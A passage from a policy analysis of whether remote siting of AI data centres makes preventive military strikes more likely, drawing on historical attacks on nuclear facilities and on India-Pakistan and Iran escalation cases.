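Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they allow for uncertainty. A Chinese government might doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy China as an independent state. Suppose China values its survival at 80 and gives each of the three a 50 per cent chance, assuming the one before it is true. Its expected loss from not striking is then 80 × 0.125, or 10, the same as the gain from striking in the model. If American restraint persuaded Beijing to halve the last probability, the expected loss would fall to 5. Beijing would then have no reason to accept the loss of 8 that comes with striking a remote site, even if it was sure that the Americans had crossed the line.

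Fear can move the figures the other way, so that a government would attack an urban site on weak evidence, and a remote site on weaker evidence because fewer people would die there. If stopping a rival that has crossed the line is worth 40 to the attacker, and r is 6, the attacker would strike the urban site once it was 22 per cent sure the rival had crossed the line, and the remote site at 11 per cent. Even with r at 12, where siting previously changed nothing, the thresholds are 39 per cent for the urban site and 28 per cent for the remote one.

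### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which states might fight over AGI and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that finding.

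They name four things that matter to a government considering an attack, as quoted by Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders:

- the kind of shift in power it expects
- how well the available ways of preventing the shift would work
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems

Remote siting directly affects only the downsides of an attack. It may also affect how well an attack would work if it gathers a country's chips into a few large campuses, but it doesn't affect whether AGI would transform the balance of power or whether war seems inevitable. The paper finds the risk highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect both to come quickly and last. Clark concludes from this that warning leaders about how powerful AI may become could make them more willing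 to attack.

The low probability of a preventive attack is some comfort to those who would build data centres remotely, but it does not show that remote siting is harmless. If leaders rarely come close to ordering an attack, siting will seldom decide whether one happens, but it could in the few crises where they do come close.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. If they are right, the more likely attacker is the country that already has AGI, and its targets would be the data centres of countries trying to catch up. Most writing about MAIM describes the reverse, in which a country that is behind attacks one that is ahead.

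A country guarding a monopoly would find it harder to assure a rival that complying will keep it safe, because it has reason to fear almost any serious AI programme abroad, including one that stays behind the red line. In the model, its gain from hitting a complying rival might be 7 instead of 4. At a cost of 8, it would strike if it were 33 per cent sure the rival had crossed the line. At any cost below 7, it would strike even if it knew the rival was complying. To be safe, the rival would have to accept staying behind indefinitely, which many governments would see as the defeat they were racing to avoid.

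### Whether anyone can see the red line

In the model, the rival either has or has not crossed a red line, but real governments would have much more trouble telling whether a rival had. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly over time.

If AI systems do a quarter of a laboratory's research, the share could rise to 60 per cent and then to 95 without anyone being able to say on which day the line was crossed. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. It also points out that general improvements in programming help AI research whether or not anyone intended them to, and that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, so a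 foreign intelligence service has little chance of predicting it.

Some of the evidence of AI progress comes from developers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that leading Chinese firms increasingly release open-source models, which let outsiders see some of what the firms can do. A company that thought a foreign government might bomb it for showing too much progress would have a good reason to stop releasing them. More usable threats could therefore deprive the attacker of evidence it needs to decide whether to strike, and deprive complying companies of one way to show how far they have progressed.

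Satellites are a poor substitute. They can show how large a campus is and whether it is drawing power, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running an intelligence recursion. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order sabotage. They could also miss a real advance, because satellites cannot detect better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals.

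A frightened government will tend to err towards striking, because a mistaken strike might be survivable, while missing a real breakthrough could mean permanent defeat. AI Frontiers describes how this could become a spiral. Each side suspects that the other will attack it if it looks close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Complying does not stop the spiral, because a state cannot easily prove that it is not close. In the model, a complying state facing a 36 per cent chance of attack could only wait, but a real one might strike first.

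In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage argues that haste makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. The volume's editors add that much depends on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Kreps's argument seems to need openness more than speed, because a fast but secret race would give rivals less time to learn what the other was doing, and each would have to decide on poorer evidence whether to attack.

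MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could check this more easily, and a state that had not built a large campus could show that it had not. But this would mean giving up or delaying much of what advanced AI offers. Such a rule would also change the question of siting, because a multi-billion-dollar campus in the desert might violate it before its owner had trained any models there.

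## Attacks on isolated nuclear facilities

Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes since 1942, and those attacks are the closest precedent for a preventive strike on AI compute. Nuclear plants, like large data centres, are expensive, hard to hide and useful for both civilian and military purposes. Many are far from cities. If remote siting makes military threats more usable, governments should have been more willing to attack nuclear plants where few civilians would die.

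In attacks on isolated nuclear facilities, a site's distance from a city had little effect on how many civilians were in danger. The presence of radioactive fuel and the risk of a war following the attack mattered much more.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The site was hardly isolated. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981) puts it 9 miles south of Baghdad, while Macau Daily Times' *This day in history* gives 18 miles.

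Israel planned the raid to limit deaths. According to JTA's *Israeli Planes Destroy Iraq Nuclear Reactor*, the government chose a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 120 foreign experts to be away. Kroeger reported that most of the 150 or so French and Italian technicians had the day off. Israel claimed to have hurt no foreigners, but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian among the dead.

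Israel cited the danger to Baghdad as a reason to bomb the reactor before it began operating. In a statement that the United Nations circulated, it said that the reactor would start up at the beginning of July or September, and that bombing it once it was "hot" would spread lethal fallout over the city and harm tens of thousands of people. After that point, the statement said, "no Government of Israel could contemplate bombing the reactor". Time's *Attack* reported that month that the prime minister, Menachem Begin, had spoken of "a horrifying wave of radioactivity".

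Begin had other reasons to hurry, including an election on 30 June, and his argument for striking before the reactor started up was convenient for a leader whom much of the world was condemning. But the physics supported it. Darya Dolzikova explains in RUSI's *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* that fresh nuclear fuel lacks the most harmful radioactive substances, which build up only once a reactor is running.

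If Begin meant what he said, concern for civilians led him to attack sooner. A government that expects a target to become too dangerous to bomb has a reason not to wait for diplomacy. Data centres have no equivalent of fuelling a reactor. In the worked example above, a strike killed more people at a half-built site than at a finished one, so an attacker worried about civilians would have a reason to wait until construction ended. A campus about to take on hospitals as customers might be an exception, because a later strike would harm their patients too.

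### Al-Kibar, 2007

Al-Kibar, in Syria's desert province of Deir ez-Zor, was much more isolated. Syria was building a reactor there with North Korean help. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating, so there was no danger of serious fallout. A search found no reliable death toll.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the air force could destroy it "no sweat". He refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning or publicly justifying it would cause "severe blowback". He also wrote that American intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

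Israel and the United States both considered bombing a building in Syria that had few neighbours. Israel bombed it, and Bush decided not to. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and would have been the most likely target of a Syrian nuclear bomb. The low civilian toll may have made Israel's decision easier, but it did not persuade Bush.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists other risks a government must weigh before such a raid, including sanctions, missile fire on Israeli cities and all-out war. It adds that waiting can remove the need for a raid, since a hostile regime may fall or outside powers may end its programme by other means, as they did in Libya. Syria did not retaliate after the 2007 raid. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have started another reactor.

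### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main sites for processing and enriching uranium. Fordow is inside a mountain about 20 miles from Qom, and Natanz is in open country, but the Isfahan complex is just outside a city of about two million people. Dolzikova writes that such plants endanger people mainly through toxic chemicals, and that the worst effects are likely to stay close to the leak. The attackers could therefore expect few deaths outside the site even at Isfahan. A search found no published estimate of expected deaths and no separate death toll for the three sites.

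The people who ran Iran's nuclear programme were less isolated than its machines. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* estimates that Israel assassinated between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists. It killed some of them in apartment buildings in Tehran, where relatives and neighbours also died. Moving AI chips to a desert would likewise leave most researchers in cities. Delaney's ladder places the assassination of researchers before missile strikes.

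The June strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that Iran was running at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed its only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. But Iran had nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges, some of which it may be able to salvage. It also had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, believes that much of this uranium lies buried at Isfahan. In *Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities*, Dolzikova judged that force alone could set the programme back only "by degrees".

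The attackers returned eight months later, on 28 February 2026, in the middle of negotiations. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran’s nuclear programme* reports that Trump's envoy had claimed the week before that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material, and that independent experts rejected this. Within days, strikes at Natanz destroyed two staff entrances to the underground halls and the building over the only vehicle ramp, according to Dnews' *Νέο χτύπημα ΗΠΑ-Ισραήλ στα πυρηνικά του Ιράν*. The halls had been out of action since June, so the aim may have been to stop Iran from recovering equipment. The IAEA expected no radiological consequences. Bombing the entrances again added little to the death toll of the wider war, which Mediafax's *AIEA confirmă atacurile asupra centralei nucleare din Natanz* put at more than 780 Iranians by then. ICIP, a Catalan peace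 institute, says that Fordow and Isfahan were apparently hit again too.

The second campaign did not settle the matter either. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* cited satellite images showing repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at the three main sites. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts had warned Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. By September, Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

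### Bushehr with and without fuel

Attackers treated Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast, very differently once it contained fuel, which makes it close to a natural experiment.

Iraq bombed Bushehr repeatedly from March 1984, while it was under construction. Fuhrmann describes these raids as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Iran reported ten deaths from an attack in November 1987, and a West German nuclear official died at the site around that time. An IAEA resolution against such strikes did not stop Iraq.

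By 2026 Bushehr was an operating plant with Russian staff and a large stock of nuclear fuel. Strikes fell around it, but the reactor survived. On 18 March a projectile destroyed a building about 350 metres from the reactor, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تحذر من خطر وقوع حادث نووي*, and in early April a fragment killed a guard. Report.az's *IAEA* (2026) reports another strike 75 metres from the perimeter, and Realitatea's *Alerta la Bushehr* reports that Russia asked permission to evacuate its staff. In July IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had not seen or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026).

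The United States and Israel could easily have destroyed the reactor, so they most likely chose not to. Fallout might have reached Gulf states that host American troops, and killing Russian engineers would have caused trouble with Moscow. The plant was also of little use for making a bomb. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much each reason mattered, but the reported American strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin plant in July suggest that the presence of fuel in the reactor was a factor.

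Strikes 75 metres from the reactor site's fence risk an accident even if they avoid the reactor itself. Attackers who accepted that much risk would probably give little weight to the safety of a few dozen engineers in a desert data centre.

### Yongbyon and other sites left alone

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is about 60 miles from Pyongyang, and in 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing it. The defence secretary, William Perry, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war". He and his former aide Ashton Carter wrote that they had been confident that bombing would destroy the reactor without spreading radioactivity.

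They feared for people much farther away, in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The Pentagon estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, in addition to civilian losses. The crisis ended with a deal that froze the reactor for some years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Yongbyon is the strongest historical case for the view that isolation matters little. An attacker could have hit the site with few immediate deaths, but fear of what would happen elsewhere was a powerful reason not to.

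Governments also decided against attacking other isolated or lightly populated nuclear sites. In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear plants, several of them in the thinly populated north-west, and his officials discussed options that included Taiwanese saboteurs and small nuclear weapons. Washington thought the military risks were too great. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Officials in Delhi feared that "the international community would condemn us".

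| Target | Nearest large city | Main danger to civilians | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr, 1980s | None | Blast | Iraq struck repeatedly |
| Osirak, 1981 | Baghdad, 9–18 miles | Fallout, once running | Israel struck before start-up |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | Pyongyang, about 60 miles | A war reaching Seoul | No strike |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | None | Blast | Israel struck after the US declined |
| Isfahan complex, 2025 | Isfahan, just outside | Local chemical leak | Struck |
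| Bushehr, 2026 | None | Fallout across the Gulf | Strikes nearby, reactor spared |

In these cases, the danger to civilians is a better predictor of whether a site was attacked than its distance from a city, which does not predict attacks. Each government that struck a nuclear site directly could expect few deaths outside it, and governments spared the two targets where an attack could have caused mass deaths, directly or through a wider war. One exception came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor, which was running, and missed.

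### What the statistics say about threat and cost

Six cases chosen for their contrasts may not be representative. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised a strike that never took place or asked another country for help with one.

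Attacks and serious plans were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests diverged. All three make a nuclear programme look more threatening. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier fighting, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Another team reran their data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the right cases were included.

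They also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states, and that concern about condemnation did not seem to influence them. If this is right, the objection to remote siting is much weaker, because a frightened government would attack even if the data centre were not remote.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, however, because the study groups planned attacks with actual ones, so India's cancelled raid on Kahuta counts the same as Israel's raid on Osirak. Fear of retaliation or condemnation could have stopped every cancelled attack without showing up clearly in such data. Fuhrmann's own later account of individual cases gives these fears a larger role, saying that they helped prevent attacks on the Chinese, North Korean and Pakistani plants.

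The two results are consistent if governments consider attacking only facilities they find threatening, and choose among those partly by the expected consequences. Remote siting might then affect whether China or the United States carried out an attack it had already planned, but it would not make a government consider attacking a data centre it did not find threatening.

### Whether raids delayed programmes

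A strike is more tempting if it would set a rival back by years rather than weeks. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. In 1991, for instance, American aircraft did not bomb some Iraqi plants because the US government did not know about them.

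Iraq after Osirak is the most disputed case. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid started a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly run, yet after a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in money and scientists. The effort ended only with the 1991 war, which he provoked by invading Kuwait.

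Sceptics add that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if anyone had caught it cheating. If they are right, Israel may have destroyed a fairly harmless reactor and prompted Iraq to start a dangerous programme.

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how far ahead the attacker is looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 20 per cent chance of building a bomb and would need five years, and that a raid raises the chance to 60 per cent but stretches the work to ten years. The raid then cuts the risk of a bomb within eight years from 20 per cent to zero, but raises the risk within twelve years from 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

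An attacker who thinks the race to superintelligence will be decided within a year or two would care mostly about how long a strike would delay its rival. If the race lasts longer, striking a rival that was not seriously racing could prompt it to start the programme the strike was meant to prevent, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a nuclear programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran restricted inspectors' access, so the attackers knew less about its programme when deciding whether to strike again. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would probably lose whatever inspections it had negotiated and have to judge the next suspicious site from satellite pictures.

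The raids that delayed nuclear programmes also came long before the threat was imminent, when the attackers had the least legal justification. A state would have a similar incentive to attack AI data centres early, before a rival crossed any red line and while the evidence was poor. Expected civilian deaths are one of the few things that might make it wait, and there would be fewer of them at a remote site.

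### The norm against attacking nuclear sites

The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid in Resolution 487, which called it a violation of the UN Charter but created no new binding prohibition. In the Council's debate, one speaker rejected Israel's claim of self-defence because Israel had faced no imminent attack. He said the Iraqi bomb existed "only in the imagination of the Israeli leaders". The IAEA's general conference passed resolutions expressing concern in 1981, 1983, 1985 and 1990, and in 2009 it declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the Charter.

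Osirak was under IAEA inspection when Israel bombed it. The agency's director general called the raid an attack on its safeguards, because a country gains less from accepting inspectors if its rivals will bomb it anyway. MAIM's supporters also want AI projects to be inspected, and one strike on an inspected data centre could make states much less willing to accept inspections.

The reaction was milder in 2007, when few leaders condemned Israel for bombing al-Kibar. In June 2025 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for all of us. The Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid, but it could not have condemned the June 2025 strikes, because the United States took part in them and has a veto. The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* argues that governments have increasingly presented force as a way to preserve the non-proliferation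 regime, and have resisted a complete ban on attacks because they want to keep the option.

The norm against attacking a working nuclear power station has held up better, but it is under strain. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since 2022, and Castelli's *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint* describes it as repeatedly shelled and operated under duress. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to nuclear power stations but not to enrichment plants. In practice, governments also seem more reluctant to attack facilities that could contaminate a region than those that could help build a bomb.

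AI compute would fall on the unprotected side of that line, because bombing a data centre poisons nobody and no agency like the IAEA exists to object. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a better model. The two countries promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they must exchange lists of the sites every year. They probably keep the promise more because each could do great harm to the other than because of any resolution.

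### How far the comparison holds for AI compute

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. When they published the comparison in September 2025, the June strikes could still be seen as a limited operation that had worked, but five months later the conflict had become a war.

The comparison also has a large gap, because every country whose nuclear sites were bombed in peacetime lacked nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not. The United States and China would each be considering a strike on a nuclear power, so North Korea's Yongbyon, which was never bombed, is a better guide to their behaviour than Syria's al-Kibar, which was bombed in 2007. Yongbyon suggests that a data centre's isolation would do little to tempt them to attack. A Gulf state that hosts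 American chips has no nuclear weapons, so its position is closer to Syria's.

Radiation makes the comparison misleading in the other direction. Bushehr was protected while it was operating because an attack could have endangered thousands of people or more, and an attack on a data centre could not endanger that many. In the worked example, moving a finished data centre out of a city saved 198 lives. The nuclear cases don't show whether a difference of that size would change a government's decision, because the attackers expected either very few deaths or a catastrophe. The voter surveys described earlier are better evidence for death tolls between those extremes.

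Compute is also easier to replace than a reactor. Iraq and Syria each depended on one facility, and France never rebuilt Osirak. A company that loses a campus can rent chips elsewhere, and it can copy a trained model to another country in advance, whereas Iran's uranium is stuck under the rubble at Isfahan. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. China, which has trouble buying advanced chips, would recover from a strike more slowly than the United States would, so an American planner has more reason to consider one.

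An attack that causes only a short delay can lead to another attack, as it did in Iran. Once Israel and the United States had decided that the programme was intolerable, they treated every sign of repair as a reason to bomb again, and because the sites were isolated, they could do so without killing many more civilians. A government that struck a remote data centre and saw new chips arriving six months later could be in the same position.

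## How a limited strike on AI compute could escalate

Whether a strike on a data centre stays limited depends largely on how the victim responds. The attacker can hit one building and announce that it wants nothing more, but the victim's government then chooses whether to absorb the loss, hit back on a similar scale or treat the strike as the start of a war. A low death toll makes the two milder responses easier to defend at home, but it also makes it easier for the attacker to strike again.

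### How governments have answered limited strikes

After Israel destroyed al-Kibar in 2007, Syrian President Bashar al-Assad pretended that the Israelis had bombed an unused military building. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. According to George W. Bush's memoir, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted secrecy because publicity might force Assad to retaliate. The site's isolation helped, since there were few witnesses to contradict the official story.

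A strike on an AI campus would be much harder to keep quiet, because the campus has customers, investors and often thousands of builders, and Epoch AI publishes satellite images of the largest ones. China might pass off a wrecked data centre as an industrial fire, but a publicly listed American company could hardly do so. Delaney suggests another way for the United States to give in without admitting it, which is to say that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation would be more convincing after a quiet cyberattack than after a missile strike.

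Iran has twice retaliated against the United States with missile strikes that it warned about in advance. In January 2020, five days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles, most of them at Al Asad, an Iraqi air base that housed American troops. It had told Iraq's prime minister shortly beforehand, and warnings from American intelligence gave the base time to move people and aircraft. Nobody died, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries. President Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down and responded with sanctions.

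That outcome depended heavily on the evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later estimated that without it the base might have lost 100 to 150 people, and said there had been a plan to retaliate if Americans died. Iran's missiles killed nobody, but hours after the attack, Iranian air-defence crews expecting an American reply shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

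In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran, again giving advance warning, fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and killed nobody. Iranian officials said they had deliberately matched the number of bombs. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours.

Iran retaliated far more heavily against Israel than against the United States during the same war. Israeli attacks killed hundreds of Iranians, including generals and scientists, and Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel. The contrast fits the idea that leaders have more room to hold back when an attack kills few people. But Iran also had more to fear from the United States, and by the time the Americans joined in, Iran had lost many of its launchers and probably wanted the war to end.

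Iran's mild reply held off another attack for only eight months. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, on a much larger scale, Iran fired on Gulf states as well as on its attackers, and Amazon's data centres were among the civilian targets it hit. The 2026 attack was too large to show how a limited strike escalates. But it suggests that a mild response works best the first time, because a government that is attacked again after responding mildly has little reason to expect that doing so again will end the attacks.

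### India and Pakistan

In those cases at most one side had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both have them, and they have exchanged limited strikes more than once.

Even a strike that seems to have killed nobody can bring a military response. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan. India claimed to have killed many militants, but satellite pictures showed little damage and Pakistan said nobody had died. The next day Pakistan responded on a small scale, bombing what it described as open ground in Indian-controlled Kashmir. It also shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it sent home two days later.

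The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan escalated further. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 7 May India attacked nine sites it linked to militant groups, and called the operation "non-escalatory" because it had avoided Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan said the attack killed 31 civilians and claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two countries used drones, artillery and missiles, and by 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases. One base India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire began that afternoon, after American officials pressed both governments to stop.

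India's decision to spare military targets lasted only three days, which suggests that a strike on a data centre could be hard to keep limited. However, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, stopped fighting after bombing each other's air bases.

The two crises also give some support to both views of low death tolls. The nearly bloodless strike of 2019 led to a shorter and milder exchange than the deadlier one of 2025. But India has gone further each time. In 2016 its soldiers raided across the line that divides Kashmir, in 2019 its aircraft bombed Pakistan itself, and in 2025 it struck Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Indian leaders may have concluded from each episode that they could go further the next time. After the 2025 ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had only paused its operations.

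### Retaliation in kind and against other targets

A government that loses a data centre might respond by destroying one of the attacker's. This has already happened during wars. Strikes hit data centres in Tehran within days of Iran's attack on Amazon, and Ukraine reportedly hit Yandex in response to Russian attacks. Destroying one data centre in return for another looks proportionate. If both sites were remote, the exchange might end there, with few deaths and both countries' AI programmes delayed, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters want.

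If two countries struck each other's data centres, their losses would rarely be even. Suppose one country has ten large campuses and its rival has four. If each destroys one of the other's campuses, the first country loses 10 per cent of its original total and the rival loses 25 per cent. Fear of retaliation in kind might deter the rival from striking first. But if the country with ten campuses struck first, the rival would lose a larger share in each exchange, so it would have a reason to attack something else, such as satellites, power grids or military bases.

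Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. By attacking an American-owned campus in the Gulf, a government could hurt American companies without striking the United States itself. The attack would also bring the host country into the conflict.

The attacker may also widen the conflict. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, and that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes for lasting dominance. Deterring such a state would require threatening things unrelated to AI, which is a move from denial to punishment. MIRI considers this move far more dangerous, because denial tends to be more stable where it is credible. A government that had planned to bomb one isolated campus might fail to deter its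 rival, and then have to choose between giving up and attacking something that mattered more.

### Striking again after the owner rebuilds

Each strike on a remote site may be less likely to start a war, but the attacker may carry out more of them. Suppose each strike starts a general war with probability w. If it doesn't, the owner rebuilds, and the attacker strikes again with probability s. The expected number of strikes is 1/(1 − s(1 − w)), and the probability that a war eventually starts is w times that number. The figures in the table are invented.

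| Site | War after any one strike (w) | Attacker strikes again (s) | Expected strikes | War in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 20% | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Remote, attacker hesitant | 10% | 50% | 1.8 | 18% |
| Remote, attacker willing | 10% | 80% | 3.6 | 36% |

In this example, remote siting halves the danger of each strike but still makes war more likely overall if the attacker strikes again more than about 64 per cent of the time. The calculation begins with the first strike, so it leaves out any effect of remote siting on whether that strike happens.

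A second strike would often kill more people than the first, because a campus under repair is full of builders. In the worked example, a strike on a finished remote site killed 62 people and one on a half-built site killed 282. An attacker that wanted to spare the builders would have to wait until the new chips were running, which is what it was trying to prevent. Iran's damaged enrichment halls were different because they had been out of action for months when the attackers returned to Natanz.

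The second target might also be at a different site. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move its training to other facilities after losing one. Many of the older facilities are in or near cities. An attacker that had accepted a few dozen deaths in the countryside could then find that stopping the training meant bombing a suburb. It might decide not to, in which case the location of the remaining sites would limit the campaign. But leaders who have already faced the diplomatic and military consequences of one strike may be reluctant to stop if it has achieved nothing.

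### Mistaking the attacker's aims

An attacker may want only to stop a single training run, but the victim has to guess the attacker's aim soon after the strike. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more aggressive than the attacker intends. The victim could see the strike as an attempt to enforce a balance, to take the lead in AI, or to weaken the country before a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

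The attacker's own AI programme would be better evidence of its aims than any statement. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But he expects that a China worried enough to attack would be willing to restrain its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. If China offered mutual limits as soon as the strike was over, it might therefore persuade Washington that the attack had a limited purpose, though American leaders would find it difficult to accept an offer from a country that had just bombed Texas or Louisiana.

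In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, David Frelinger says that governments competing over AI may behave unpredictably because so much depends on what they expect to happen later. He sees many opportunities for misunderstanding during the transition to more advanced AI and calls some of the fears "self-induced". A mistaken forecast could lead to the first strike, and the victim might then misread that strike.

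Unlike a missile, a fire or a cut cable does not show where it came from, and at an unpopular rural campus it could be the work of angry neighbours, a foreign intelligence service or both. RAND's *Infinite Potential* tested this kind of crisis in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a different scenario, in which players again needed to know who was behind an attack before they could shape a response.

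If a government takes a long time to identify an attacker, tempers have time to cool. But several unexplained incidents can also accumulate, and once the government identifies the attacker, it may retaliate for all of them at once.

### Military systems on the same site

Destroying a data centre that an army uses may harm the army as well as the AI project. A commander who suddenly lost a tool for planning or intelligence analysis, such as the Claude model that American forces reportedly used against Iran, would have good reason to ask whether a larger attack was coming. This would be true even if the attacker wanted only to stop a training run and did not know that the military used the data centre.

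In 2018 James Acton, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the most dangerous version of this problem, which he called "entanglement". Some radars, satellites and communications systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy that attacked them during a conventional war could appear to be preparing for a nuclear one. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar station in Armavir, southern Russia, that is part of the country's early-warning system for nuclear missiles. American officials raised their concerns with Kyiv. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though this is only one case.

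Commercial data centres are unlikely to hold anything as sensitive as nuclear launch systems, which governments can keep physically separate from outside networks. But after a strike, the attacker may not know what the victim has lost, so it might misjudge how the victim will react. Moving a shared data centre to the countryside doesn't solve this problem, and may even mislead the attacker, because an isolated building with few neighbours looks like a simple target.

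### Missiles that may look nuclear

The type of weapon used could cause more alarm than the damage it does. If China launched a DF-41 or DF-5B, both of which can reach the United States, Delaney thinks Washington could not recognise the missile as conventional. Satellites and radar can detect a launch and show where a missile is heading, but not whether its warhead is nuclear. A missile from China would take about half an hour to arrive, and the president would have only part of that time to decide whether to wait for impact before responding.

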